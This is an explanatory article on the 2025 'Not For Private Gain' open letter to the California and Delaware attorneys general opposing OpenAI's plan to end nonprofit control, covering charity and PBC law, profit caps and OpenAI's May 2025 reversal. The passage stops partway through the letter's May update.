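# "Not For Private Gain": the 2025 open letter against OpenAI's for-profit restructuring

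## What did OpenAI plan to change, and who objected?

OpenAI began as a charity, and in April 2025 that charity still controlled the whole business, but its board was considering a plan to hand control to a for-profit company. *Not for Private Gain* is an open letter about the plan to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings. Former OpenAI employees, law professors, economists, AI researchers and nonprofit groups signed it, asking the two attorneys general to make OpenAI explain the plan, and to stop it. Page Hedley, a lawyer who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, was the main author. The group sent the letter on April 17 and published it on April 23.

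### A charity with a company underneath

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and several others started OpenAI as a nonprofit research lab in December 2015. In their announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), they said their goal was to advance digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". According to OpenAI (2024), donors gave $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk. Cloud companies also contributed computing credits.

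The dispute centres on the wording of OpenAI's mission, which OpenAI rephrased around 2019, after the charity was founded. Its amended articles of incorporation, from April 2020, state the purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The nonprofit-law scholar Rose Chan Loui quotes more of the clause, which allows the charity to pursue this purpose by conducting or funding research and by supporting safety policy and education. The purpose therefore does not oblige OpenAI to build AGI itself, and a good part of the later argument depended on that point.

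By 2019 OpenAI's leaders estimated that building AGI would cost about $10 billion, far more than donors would give. Altman later said they wanted "some of the benefits of capitalism, but not too much". They set up a for-profit subsidiary, first a limited partnership and later a limited liability company (the LLC), in which investors and employees could hold stakes.

The charity ran this subsidiary through OpenAI GP LLC, a small manager company that it wholly owned and that had the power to govern the subsidiary. In a May 2025 update to *Not for Private Gain*, Hedley and four co-authors stressed that this gave the charity much more control than a large shareholding would. Shareholders elect directors and vote on a few fundamental transactions, while a manager runs the company itself.

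OpenAI's legal documents also put the mission first. The LLC's operating agreement, the contract that sets its internal rules, put the duty to the mission and to the principles in the OpenAI Charter, a public statement from 2018, ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit". OpenAI (2019) showed the big purple boxes saying this at the start of its investor and employee paperwork, and explained that signers accepted the Charter's priority even if they lost their whole stake. OpenAI also warned investors that the company might never make a profit and could put all its cash back into research. It did not publish the full operating agreement, but a nearly identical warning appears on the first page of OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed a holding company for employees' stakes. Chan Loui points out that investors' agreements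 even included a recommendation to treat the money "in the spirit of a donation".

Only a minority of the charity's directors could hold financial stakes in the subsidiary, and only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, such as payouts.

### The profit cap

The 2019 structure limited what each investor could earn. Everything above the limit belonged to the charity. If $I$ is the sum invested, $m$ the agreed multiple and $R$ the total return on that stake, then

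$$\text{investor receives } \min(R,\, mI), \qquad \text{charity receives } \max(0,\, R - mI).$$

Under the 100-fold cap that OpenAI announced for its first round, a hypothetical investor who put in $1 billion could receive at most $100 billion. If the stake returned $30 billion, the investor would keep all of it and the charity would get none. If it returned $150 billion, the investor would keep $100 billion and the charity would get $50 billion. With a fivefold cap, the investor would keep only $5 billion of that $150 billion, and the charity would get $145 billion.

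No outsider can do this calculation for OpenAI as a whole, because OpenAI never fully disclosed the later caps. The 100-fold cap applied only to the first round, though Chan Loui and many others give it as if it covered every investor. That round raised a little over $100 million, so its investors could receive over $10 billion in total. Microsoft's $1 billion investment came later that year and was not part of the round, as Fortune (2019) reported. OpenAI negotiated the cap case by case for later investors and expected lower multiples. According to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits", and press reports from 2023 said the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, though OpenAI had not acknowledged this. If that increase compounds, a fivefold cap becomes about 31-fold after ten years.

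The high cap would hardly matter if OpenAI did merely very well. It was meant for the case where OpenAI built AGI, when its leaders expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than they would owe investors and staff. The charity's claim on the excess was therefore worth either little or an enormous amount, depending on whether one believed them. The charity also held an ordinary capped stake. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told Bonta that the charity had received this stake in 2019 in exchange for assets it moved into the subsidiary, at a price based on an independent valuation.

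### What the law asks of a charity, and who enforces it

A charity has no shareholders. Its directors owe fiduciary duties (legal duties of loyalty and care) to the organisation and its purpose, for the sake of the people it is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means everyone.

The leading Delaware case is *Oberly v. Kirby*, which the state's Supreme Court decided in 1991. Fred Kirby had forced his siblings off a family foundation's board and replaced them with his wife and children, and the foundation had sold a large block of shares back to Alleghany, a company where he was also a director. The court held that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a "special duty" to advance that purpose and protect the charity's assets. They exceed their legal powers if their actions pose a "palpable and identifiable threat" to the purpose. Hedley's group based its argument on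 these statements. But the same passage said that judges cannot second-guess the wisdom of a charity's facially valid decisions any more than those of a business, and the court found the share sale fair. Delaware law holds directors strictly to a charity's purpose but gives them fairly wide discretion over how to serve it, so the two sides can dispute whether a given decision concerns the purpose or the means of serving it.

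The attorney general enforces a charity's legal duties because its beneficiaries are too many and too indefinite to act for themselves. Brody, in a law review article, traces this role to the English idea of the sovereign as father of the country. In the Kirby case, Delaware's attorney general complained that this left the public dependent on "the inclination and budget of a public official". The court answered that the law plainly puts the burden on the attorney general. In practice, almost nobody else can act for the public if the attorneys general let a charity's plan go through.

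The attorneys general of Delaware and California had authority over OpenAI, Delaware's because OpenAI's founders incorporated the charity there and California's because the charity operates and holds assets there. The California Government Code gives the state's attorney general primary responsibility for protecting charitable assets and making charities comply with their articles of incorporation. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI states that this responsibility extends to out-of-state nonprofits.

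A charity that wants to change its purpose, at least for assets it already holds, must go to court with the attorney general as a party. Chan Loui explains that under the legal test, called *cy pres*, the old purpose must have become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful, and the new one must be close to it. She thinks OpenAI is avoiding this test by treating its plan as a change in its activities rather than its purpose.

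### How a public benefit corporation differs

A Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with a stated public benefit. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. A director meets this duty by making an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of sound judgement would approve it.

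The larger difference is who can sue. A PBC's public benefit purpose does not give its directors a duty to the public. Only shareholders can sue over the balance directors strike, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares. At the $300 billion valuation of OpenAI's spring 2025 funding round, 2% would have been worth about $6 billion. If the company lists on a stock exchange, shareholders need only 2% or $2 million of shares, whichever is less.

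A July 2026 ruling has since made the directors' side of this clearer. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, describe how shareholders sued over a rescue of MPower Financing, a PBC short of cash, in which two existing lenders raised their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation who sell control must seek the best price for shareholders. The Court of Chancery held that PBC directors have no such duty, and it dismissed the case. That counts against one phrase in the letter's conclusion, where the signatories wrote that a PBC has "legal duties to prioritize shareholder returns". (Earlier in the letter they had put it correctly: directors must *consider* those returns.)

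Still, the ruling allows PBC directors to favour the public benefit but does not require them to, and the shareholders who went to court were unhappy about money. In the May 2025 update, Hedley and co-authors wrote that they knew of no reported case, in more than a decade of the PBC law, in which shareholders had enforced a company's public benefit.

### The plan of December 2024

On December 27, 2024, OpenAI published the plan that its board was evaluating. The LLC would become a Delaware PBC with ordinary shares, and its stated public benefit would be OpenAI's mission. The charity would exchange its interest in the LLC for shares in the PBC, at a value set by independent financial advisers. The charity would then hire its own leadership and staff and fund work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI said it mainly needed the change to raise capital, because investors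 at this scale wanted conventional equity.

OpenAI wrote in that announcement that the PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", and the only new tasks it gave the charity were philanthropic. It did not say that the charity would give up control, but the signatories correctly inferred this. In October 2025, Jennings's office described the first proposal as one that would have removed the nonprofit from overseeing OpenAI's for-profit activities (Delaware News, 2025).

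The same mission would have appeared in both organisations' papers, but the plan changed who made the final decisions about what OpenAI built and released. Under the LLC, a single board bound by charity law made them. Under the plan, the PBC's directors would make them and could weigh the mission against shareholders' returns, while the charity became one shareholder among several. OpenAI did not say how large the charity's stake would be. Chan Loui expected a minority stake and compared the charity's future role to that of a typical corporate foundation. The attorneys general could still have supervised how the charity managed its shares and spent its money, but they would have had no direct authority over a PBC board that chose profit over the mission.

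Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, reported that OpenAI had to restructure by the end of 2025 to secure all of a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank. According to Chan Loui, $20 billion was at risk.

### Who wrote and signed the letter

Hedley had recently left an AI policy job at the grant-making adviser Longview Philanthropy. According to the newsletter Obsolete, which obtained the 25-page letter before publication, the other principal authors were Sunny Gandhi, political director of the advocacy group Encode AI, and Tyler Whitmer, founder of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Nathan Calvin of Encode also signed.

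The letter's site lists 35 people and two organisations as signatories, the organisations being the Center for Humane Technology and the Tech Oversight Project. Ten of the people had worked at OpenAI: Hedley, Scott Aaronson, Steven Adler, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Gretchen Krueger, Ryan Lowe, Girish Sastry, Nisan Stiennon and Anish Tondwalkar. (Goldman counted nine, leaving out Hedley.) Between them, they worked there from 2017 to 2024, so the group had seen OpenAI both as a plain charity and under the 2019 structure. Less than two weeks earlier, Adler, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Krueger and Sastry had been among twelve former employees who asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Lawrence Lessig of Harvard Law School, who filed that request for them, also signed the letter.

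Three signatories are Nobel laureates: Geoffrey Hinton, who won the physics prize for his work on neural networks, and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. The AI researchers Stuart Russell and Margaret Mitchell also signed, as did the corporate-law scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Michael Dorff, who has written a book on public benefit corporations. The list does not include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, anonymous OpenAI staff or the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had died a year earlier, although some accounts of the letter name one or more of them as signatories.

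Several signatories added their own statements. Hart called the change of governance "dangerous". Hinton wrote that he was glad of an effort "that does not involve Elon Musk", whose own AI company competes with OpenAI, to hold OpenAI to its mission. Earlier that month, a separate coalition of California nonprofits had petitioned Bonta, focusing much of its attention on whether the charity would get a fair price, while Hedley's group held that no price would be enough.

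## What did the letter argue, and how strong was the case?

*Not for Private Gain* bases its case on the premise that OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, rather than to build AGI itself. It supports this reading with OpenAI's own statements. Brockman said in a 2019 interview that "the true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI", and the Charter counts the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others build safe and beneficial AGI. On this reading, a change that helps OpenAI win the race to AGI does not automatically serve the charity, so the board would have to show that humanity gains from it.

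The Charter also contains the sentence that best supports OpenAI's side. In it, OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to affect how AGI turns out, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. The signatories quoted this too. Both sides therefore accepted that staying at the frontier could serve the charity's purpose, but disagreed about what the charity could give up to stay there.

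The signatories wrote in a footnote that OpenAI had promised to meet a higher standard and had benefited from being a charity. They argued that it should not drop its structure under the pressure its leaders had designed that structure to withstand. They did not claim that a commercial company could never build AGI responsibly.

### The six safeguards

The letter includes a table of six safeguards that the plan would remove or put in doubt. In shortened form:

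| Safeguard | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| The mission ranks above profit | Yes | No |
| Leaders owe the mission a duty that attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No |
| Investors' profits have a cap, and the nonprofit gets the rest | Yes | Rumoured no |
| Independent directors hold a majority on the board | Yes | Unknown |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Yes | No by default |
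| OpenAI keeps its stop-and-assist commitment | Yes | Unknown |

The last row refers to the Charter's promise that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had himself praised the first five safeguards. *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate*, from May 2023, says that OpenAI's "unusual structure" keeps it focused on its long-term mission. It then lists the nonprofit's full control of the business, the directors' duty to the mission, the majority of independent directors, the profit caps, and the reservation of AGI for the nonprofit to govern. Altman had praised stop-and-assist in a podcast two months earlier.

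This testimony was probably the signatories' best evidence. They had to show that losing the safeguards would threaten the purpose, and OpenAI had already told Congress that the safeguards protected that purpose. Brockman had also written on the forum Hacker News in 2019 that OpenAI did not become a PBC because it needed custom rules, including a fiduciary duty to the Charter, capped returns and full control by the nonprofit.

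Some rows of the table have much stronger support than others. The first two follow from the law on PBCs, which allows directors to favour the mission but does not require them to. The row on AGI is an inference from the rule that a company owns what it builds unless a contract provides otherwise. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft excluded AGI, and Fortune (2024) expected that exclusion and the limits on investors' returns to change under a more conventional structure. For the row on profit caps, the signatories relied on press reports that recent investors had made their money conditional on removing the caps. OpenAI had not commented publicly on the matters in the two "unknown" rows.

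### Why no price would be enough

If the charity's control protects its purpose, selling that control at a fair price does not solve the problem. The signatories asked readers to imagine a charity devoted to the safe development of nuclear technology that controlled the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In 1943 it sells control to a company and spends the proceeds on other good causes. The money might do a lot of good, but the charity could no longer influence what happened to the bomb. The signatories saw OpenAI's plan to fund health care, education and science as similar.

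The comparison somewhat overstates OpenAI's position. In 1943 nobody else was close to a bomb, while OpenAI had several strong rivals in 2025, so control of OpenAI gave the charity only partial influence over AGI. But the charity could not have bought even that much influence elsewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, raised a related worry when the plan came out. He feared that a well-funded nonprofit would leave the PBC free to turn into a "normal company".

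"Not For Private Gain" cites the case of the Milton Hershey School Trust as a precedent. The trust, which supports a school for needy children in Pennsylvania, held 77% of the votes in Hershey Foods and tried to sell its stake in 2002. The state's attorney general went to court and won an injunction. According to a footnote in the letter, the court found that "even a control premium," the extra amount a buyer pays for control, "would be inadequate."

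The trial judge, Warren Morgan, asked whether the premium was "a reasonable trade-off" for giving up control permanently, but left that question for a fuller hearing without deciding it. He granted a temporary injunction mainly because a sale was likely to harm Hershey's workers and the surrounding community. Colins (2002), writing for the appeal court in *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust*, upheld the injunction on the undemanding test that Morgan had "apparently reasonable grounds" for it, and one judge dissented. The question was never settled because the trustees dropped the sale. Morgan then dismissed the injunction as moot but ordered the trust to notify the attorney general of any future plan to sell, as PLANSPONSOR reported.

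The intervention may also have hurt the children. In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, Klick and Sitkoff (2008) compared Hershey's share price with what would have been expected from the wider market's performance. The shares gained over 25% on news of the sale and lost nearly 12% after it was cancelled. Klick and Sitkoff put the cost to the trust at roughly $850 million, and they noted that the attorney general was running for governor at the time.

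Hershey is therefore a weak legal precedent, though it shows that an attorney general can stop a charity from selling control before the sale happens. On the facts, OpenAI's charity had a better reason to refuse money than Hershey's did, because controlling an AGI company directly helps a charity whose purpose is to make AGI go well, while the school that Hershey's charity supports can run on the income from any good investment and doesn't need a chocolate company.

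Two California cases the signatories quoted fit their argument better. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, the court held that a charity may use contributions only for the purposes for which it received them. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*, the court wrote that the issue was whether the use matched the charity's purpose, "not the desirability of the new use." Under that rule, charitable work in health care would not make up for abandoning work on AGI.

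### Does *Oberly v. Kirby* settle it?

The letter's main legal authority is *Oberly v. Kirby*, the Delaware case on threats to a charity's purpose. Delaware's attorney general lost that case on every claim. He had wanted the court to apply trust law, which almost entirely prohibits self-dealing by trustees. The judges instead applied the "far more flexible and adaptable principles of corporate law" because the charity's founder had set it up as a corporation rather than a trust, as OpenAI's founders also did.

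The judges never had to decide what counts as a threat to a charity's purpose in a case like OpenAI's. The Kirby foundation had a very broad purpose, covering religious, scientific, literary and educational causes, and its business was to hold investments and give away the profits. Swapping one block of shares for another of similar value barely affected either. To decide whether the foundation's members should have approved the swap, the court asked whether it was out of the ordinary and substantially affected the foundation's "existence and purpose". A transfer of control over everything OpenAI builds would come much closer to meeting that description, although the court was considering the need for member approval, not what threatens a charity's purpose.

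The signatories also quoted a footnote from the judgment, in which the court wrote that even disinterested directors cannot validly approve a transaction that clearly threatens the charity's purpose. They did not quote the end of the footnote, where the court left open how strictly judges should review such an approval and put the burden of proof, at the very least, on the attorney general.

If directors have a personal interest in the deal and no independent committee approves it, the burden shifts to them to prove that the deal was entirely fair. It therefore mattered who on OpenAI's board stood to gain. Altman denied reports that he would receive a 7% stake in the new company.

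On these passages alone, a Delaware judge could have ruled for either side. The signatories could cite OpenAI's own explanation of why control mattered. OpenAI could reply that the board was choosing how to pursue an unchanged purpose, and that judges leave such choices to directors. The signatories' case was strong enough to justify an investigation and give the attorneys general leverage. But the letter presents the law as clearer than it was.

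### OpenAI's reasons and the signatories' replies

OpenAI's main reason for restructuring was its need for capital. In an April 2025 court filing in Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2025) stated that training GPT-4 took 67 times as much computing power as training GPT-3 had three years earlier. Investors in the latest funding rounds had insisted on terms that let them withhold money, or take it back with interest, if OpenAI did not simplify its structure. The structure also made hiring harder, because all of OpenAI's significant competitors could offer staff ordinary shares, while OpenAI could offer only profit interests, which are less familiar.

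The signatories replied that OpenAI's leaders had accepted competitive disadvantages when they designed the structure. They also argued that a stronger OpenAI helps the mission only if humanity is better off with OpenAI building AGI before its rivals. They thought the main reason to believe this was OpenAI's legal duty to put humanity first, which the plan would remove to help OpenAI win.

OpenAI could answer that the PBC's certificate would state the same mission. But its lawyers did not treat PBC status as much of a safeguard when a rival had it. In its May 2025 reply to the petition from California nonprofits, OpenAI described Musk's xAI as a PBC without a charitable mission and warned against letting such companies reach AGI first.

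In the December 2024 announcement, OpenAI also complained that its structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". The signatories responded convincingly that a charity's board may already consider investors' interests when doing so serves the charity's purpose, for instance by offering terms that attract money. But the board cannot favour investors at the purpose's expense, and the signatories suspected that OpenAI wanted permission to do so.

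The signatories were also unimpressed by the promise of "one of the best resourced non-profits in history." The charity would get shares in exchange for an economic interest it already owned, and OpenAI had put no value on the control the charity would lose. The charity could already make grants under the old structure, and gave away over $10 million in the 2020 fiscal year and about $2.6 million in 2023. But the signatories gave OpenAI too little credit on this point. Much of the charity's wealth was a claim on profits above the caps, which might never arrive, while it could sell or borrow against shares much sooner.

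The signatories also anticipated a defense of the restructuring based on competition with China. OpenAI had not made this argument, but it had warned the White House in a policy submission that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake American AI by 2030. The signatories answered that OpenAI was not the only American company at the frontier, and that if an American victory was essential, it could give its computing power, staff and technology to another American company or to the government. They added that a profit-driven OpenAI might sell technology abroad against the national interest, citing the chipmaker Nvidia's lobbying against export controls.

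This is one of the weaker replies. OpenAI would probably be helping an ordinary commercial company that no charity controls, and the signatories' main complaint was that the plan would put AGI under the control of such a company.

### Could OpenAI have kept up under the old rules?

OpenAI built GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 while a charity controlled it and investors' returns were capped, so the structure had not kept it from building leading models until then. It is harder to know whether it could continue that way. In its May 2025 reply, OpenAI told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of the structure, but it did not name them or say how much investment it had lost. It cited rivals' spending plans for that year, up to $65 billion at Meta and $75 billion at Google. Few investors could supply such sums on unusual terms. The signatories did not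 estimate how much OpenAI could still raise with capped returns, or propose another way to raise the money.

*Not For Private Gain* made a stronger case when it questioned the need to end nonprofit control. Removing the profit caps makes the shares more attractive, but control by a charity is a separate feature, and OpenAI had not explained why it also had to be removed. The December announcement omits one likely reason. According to *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*, investors reportedly balked at nonprofit control after the nonprofit's board fired Altman in November 2023.

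Later events supported the signatories on this point. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and it completed the restructuring that October on that basis. Taylor, OpenAI's chair, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that closing the deal gave the company "the ability to keep pushing the frontier of AI". Investors had accepted ordinary shares in a company formally controlled by a charity. OpenAI may still have been right about the caps, since nobody tested whether it could have raised the same money with them.

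OpenAI also had a more everyday use for the capital than the race to AGI. Altman told the Senate in May 2025 that the company needed it to deliver its tools at the quality and availability people want. Fortune (2025) noted that he barely touched on AI safety, which had filled his testimony two years earlier.

### Had the safeguards already failed?

To show that OpenAI was no safer than its rivals, the signatories listed things it had done in recent years:

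- It had reportedly cut back its safety testing, and had rushed tests to meet a release date.
- It had failed to give its safety team the 20% of computing power it had promised.
- It had lobbied privately against regulation while supporting it in public.
- It had pressed departing employees into severe non-disparagement agreements.

Some of these claims rest on anonymous sources, including the one about computing power, which the letter states as plain fact.

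All of this happened while the charity was in control, so the list is also evidence against the structure that the signatories wanted to keep. They responded to this problem in a footnote, writing that the existing structure at least provides an enforceable commitment, and that if OpenAI oversteps it, "the answer is to enforce it".

That works as an argument against the plan, because weak enforcement of a duty is a poor reason to abolish it. It is less convincing as a defence of the old structure. The signatories cited no occasion when an attorney general had enforced OpenAI's purpose, and much of the conduct on their list would be hard to challenge in court. For example, how long to test a model looks like the kind of decision that Delaware judges leave to directors.

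The firing of Altman is an even harder case for them, and the letter's main text does not discuss it. The board used its strongest power, but he was back as chief executive within days. OpenAI credits his return to support from virtually all its employees. The California nonprofits attributed that support to the employees' financial stakes. OpenAI called this an "outrageous claim" with no evidence behind it. Whatever the employees' motives, the charity's legal control was not enough to keep Altman out once the people who ran the business opposed his firing.

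### What the signatories asked for

The signatories first asked the attorneys general to put 13 questions to OpenAI. One was what had changed between May 2023, when Altman told Congress that the safeguards kept OpenAI on its mission, and September 2024, when OpenAI began to treat them as obstacles. Others concerned the board: whether it had approved funding that depended on the restructuring, which directors had taken part in the decision, and whether any of them would receive equity. The answers could have affected who had to prove what in court. The signatories also wanted OpenAI's internal estimates of the profits above the caps, because without them nobody could tell what the charity would be giving up.

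The most awkward question for OpenAI was whether it considered other frontier AI companies aligned with its mission. If so, it mattered less who built AGI first, and OpenAI's promise to stop competing with another project and assist it might one day apply to a rival. If not, OpenAI would have to explain why a public benefit corporation with ordinary investors would be any better than those companies.

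The letter's second request was to stop the plan and keep the safeguards in the table, above all the charity's control. The signatories wanted directors and other parties with a special interest to be able to enforce the mission in court, so that enforcement would not depend on the attorneys general alone. But they accepted that this was not enough, since the safeguards had not stopped OpenAI's management from trying to remove them. They asked the attorneys general to remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision, which the Kirby judges had said courts could do to a "faithless fiduciary". They wanted the remaining board to have a majority without financial interests in the business, enough expertise to notice when the company was departing from its mission, and its own staff and budget. Management would have to report possible conflicts with the mission promptly,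 and the attorneys general, or an independent body they appointed, would oversee the changes.

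## How did OpenAI respond, and what changed in May 2025?

OpenAI's first reply to the letter talked about the nonprofit's resources and did not address the signatories' main objection, that the nonprofit would lose control. In a statement that Goldman published on April 23, a spokesperson said the nonprofit "will be strengthened" and would grow as the for-profit grew. The spokesperson also compared the planned PBC to Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". The letter's organisers replied that none of the former OpenAI employees who signed it worked at Anthropic.

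OpenAI had probably reused an older statement. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) quoted almost the same line on April 11, from OpenAI's response to the twelve former employees who wanted to file a brief in Musk's case. The line was true of that group, because one of the twelve, Todor Markov, worked at Anthropic. In a declaration filed with the brief, Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity" and described the Charter as a "smoke screen" for attracting idealistic staff. He told Goldman that much of his savings was in OpenAI equity, so he could lose a lot of money if Musk won.

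The judge refused to accept the brief. *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v OpenAI*, by the forum user TFD, quotes her explanation that the brief contained "factual assertions" and did not help with the legal issues she had to decide. The attorneys general can investigate facts, so they were a better audience for the former employees' claims.

### Keep control, or move the assets?

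OpenAI's opponents did not agree on a remedy. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, which had been writing to Bonta since January 2024, wanted the nonprofit dissolved. In December 2024 it wrote to both attorneys general. Public Citizen's *OpenAI's For-Profit Transformation Payments Must Go to New, Independent Charitable Enterprise* argues that the nonprofit lost its independence in November 2023, when Altman returned and the directors who had fired him left. Altman ran the company and sat on the nonprofit's board, so Public Citizen did not trust that board to negotiate a fair price with the company. It wanted the payment, which it put at well over $30 billion, to go to a new charity.

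The California coalition made a similar request on April 9. More than 50 leaders of nonprofits, unions and foundations signed the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which asks Bonta to sue OpenAI, halt the restructuring and transfer the charity's assets to independent charities. The petitioners wanted any valuation to include the nonprofit's right to control OpenAI and total at least the $97.4 billion that Musk and other investors bid in February. Their model was the conversion of nonprofit health providers into companies in the 1990s, when California regulators made sure the proceeds funded independent foundations.

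Hedley's group thought no price would be enough. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, questioned this in a May podcast interview with Hedley, *Page Hedley and Gad Weiss on OpenAI's Latest Corporate Governance Pivot* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2025). He asked why a nonprofit with, say, a trillion dollars could not serve its mission better without a company to run. Hedley answered that donors who only wanted a share of AI's profits for charity had more direct ways to get one. He added that money would not let the nonprofit's board hold back a model for two months to finish safety tests.

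That answer assumes the board would be willing to hold the model back. Public Citizen and the petitioners thought the existing board would not, and if they were right, leaving it in control would achieve little. Hedley's group also worried about the board, so it had asked the attorneys general to remove compromised directors. But it still wanted to repair the nonprofit, which the other two campaigns had given up on.

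### The announcement of May 5

On May 5, in a post titled "Evolving OpenAI's structure", OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business after all. The LLC would still become a PBC with the same mission as the nonprofit, and the nonprofit would be a large shareholder. Everyone would hold ordinary stock, so the profit caps would end. Taylor wrote that the board decided to keep the nonprofit in control after "hearing from civic leaders" and talking to the offices of both attorneys general.

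In a letter to employees, Altman explained why the rest of the plan was still necessary. He wrote that OpenAI could not meet demand for its products and that making them available to everyone would take hundreds of billions of dollars, perhaps trillions. He thought the caps had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies".

He had a point, because competition makes it less likely that any one company will earn the enormous profits the caps were meant for. But the caps cost investors nothing if profits stay below them. Removing the caps matters only if profits exceed them, and in that case the charity loses money.

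Altman also interpreted the mission in a way that suited a growing business. He wrote that providing ChatGPT to so many people was one of the most direct ways OpenAI could imagine to fulfil its mission. On this view, a board would seldom see profit and the mission conflict, since selling more AI to more people serves both. The signatories worried about cases where the two do conflict, such as a rushed safety test.

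O'Brien and Beaty (2025), in *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*, reported more details from a call with journalists. Taylor said the nonprofit would choose the PBC's directors, and that the two boards would probably have the same members at first. He would not say how large the nonprofit's stake would be. Altman admitted that a "fully normal company" might find it easier to raise money, but said the new plan was "well over the bar" of what OpenAI needed.

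ProMarket's *OpenAI abandons move to for-profit status after backlash* (2025) reports that Altman said SoftBank remained committed to its full investment, while Microsoft had not yet approved the plan. *What OpenAI told California's attorney general* reports that SoftBank's finance chief said on an earnings call that "nothing has really changed". Either nonprofit control had never been much of an obstacle for SoftBank, or the company expected the new form of control to be weak.

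### Why did OpenAI change course?

OpenAI reversed its plan 18 days after Hedley's group sent the letter, but the attorneys general had been looking into the plan since late 2024. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) dates the start of Jennings's review to October 9, 2024, and attributes OpenAI's change of plan to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. Bonta's office asked OpenAI for information late in 2024, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. Neither Jennings's account nor OpenAI's announcement mentions the letter.

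Musk's lawsuit may also have influenced the decision. Altman reportedly told journalists that the lawsuit had nothing to do with it. Oreskovic (2025) responded to that claim with a sarcastic "Sure" in *OpenAI's retreat from shedding its nonprofit control raises new questions*. The week before the announcement, a federal judge had dismissed some of Musk's claims but allowed others to go to trial.

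Musk's bid for OpenAI gave its leaders another reason to keep voting power with the nonprofit. In February the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, which could help fend off a hostile takeover. Hedley's "cynical, best guess" on the podcast was that OpenAI had repackaged this idea as a concession.

In April, Bonta declined to join Musk's lawsuit. According to Fidelity's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, his reasons were that Musk had not shown the lawsuit would benefit the public and seemed to want the charity's assets for his own purposes.

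The attorneys general probably deserve most of the credit for OpenAI's concession. They could block the deal, and both OpenAI and Jennings's office named their involvement as a cause. The letter may have helped by showing them how much support nonprofit control had. The concession was also closer to what Hedley's group wanted than to what Public Citizen or the petitioners wanted. But that is weak evidence of the group's influence, because Jennings's office says she had focused on nonprofit control since her review began.

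### The second letter

On May 12, Hedley, Whitmer, Calvin, Dorff and Vivian Dong, Whitmer's colleague at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sent the attorneys general an update, Not For Private Gain (2025). They called the new plan a possible "step in the right direction". Because OpenAI had published few details, they assumed that Delaware's default rules would apply wherever OpenAI had not promised something else. On that assumption, the new plan restored none of the six safeguards in their original table. The rumoured loss of the profit caps had also been confirmed.

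They argue first that the PBC's directors would have to balance the mission against profit no matter who elected them. Suppose the directors release a model early because they think shareholders' interests outweigh the added risk. The nonprofit might be able to fire them, but the new directors would have the same duty and might feel obliged to make the same choice.

The MPower Financing ruling weakens this part of the argument, because the nonprofit could look for replacements who would favour the mission, although the default rules would not require them to.

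The nonprofit's powers would also shrink when it went from managing the LLC to holding votes in the PBC. The group quoted the Delaware Supreme Court's statement that a majority of the votes "does not in itself place a shareholder in a position of active control". A board that can only replace directors may not be able to step in before a model is released. In early May, press reports suggested that OpenAI had not even decided whether the nonprofit could fire the PBC's directors.

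These limits on the nonprofit would also limit the attorneys general, who have authority over the nonprofit's board but not the PBC's. The nonprofit managed the LLC, so the attorneys general could challenge a business decision as a breach of the nonprofit's own duties. With a PBC, they would have to argue that the nonprofit had misused its votes or failed to use them.

The group proposed to fix the first problem in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, which would state that directors and officers owe their primary duty to the mission and the Charter. It then offered two ways to make that duty enforceable and asked the attorneys general to require one of them:

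- OpenAI could give the nonprofit, by contract, at least the powers it had over the LLC, including the power to fire the PBC's directors and executives. Later amendments or new share issues could not weaken these powers.
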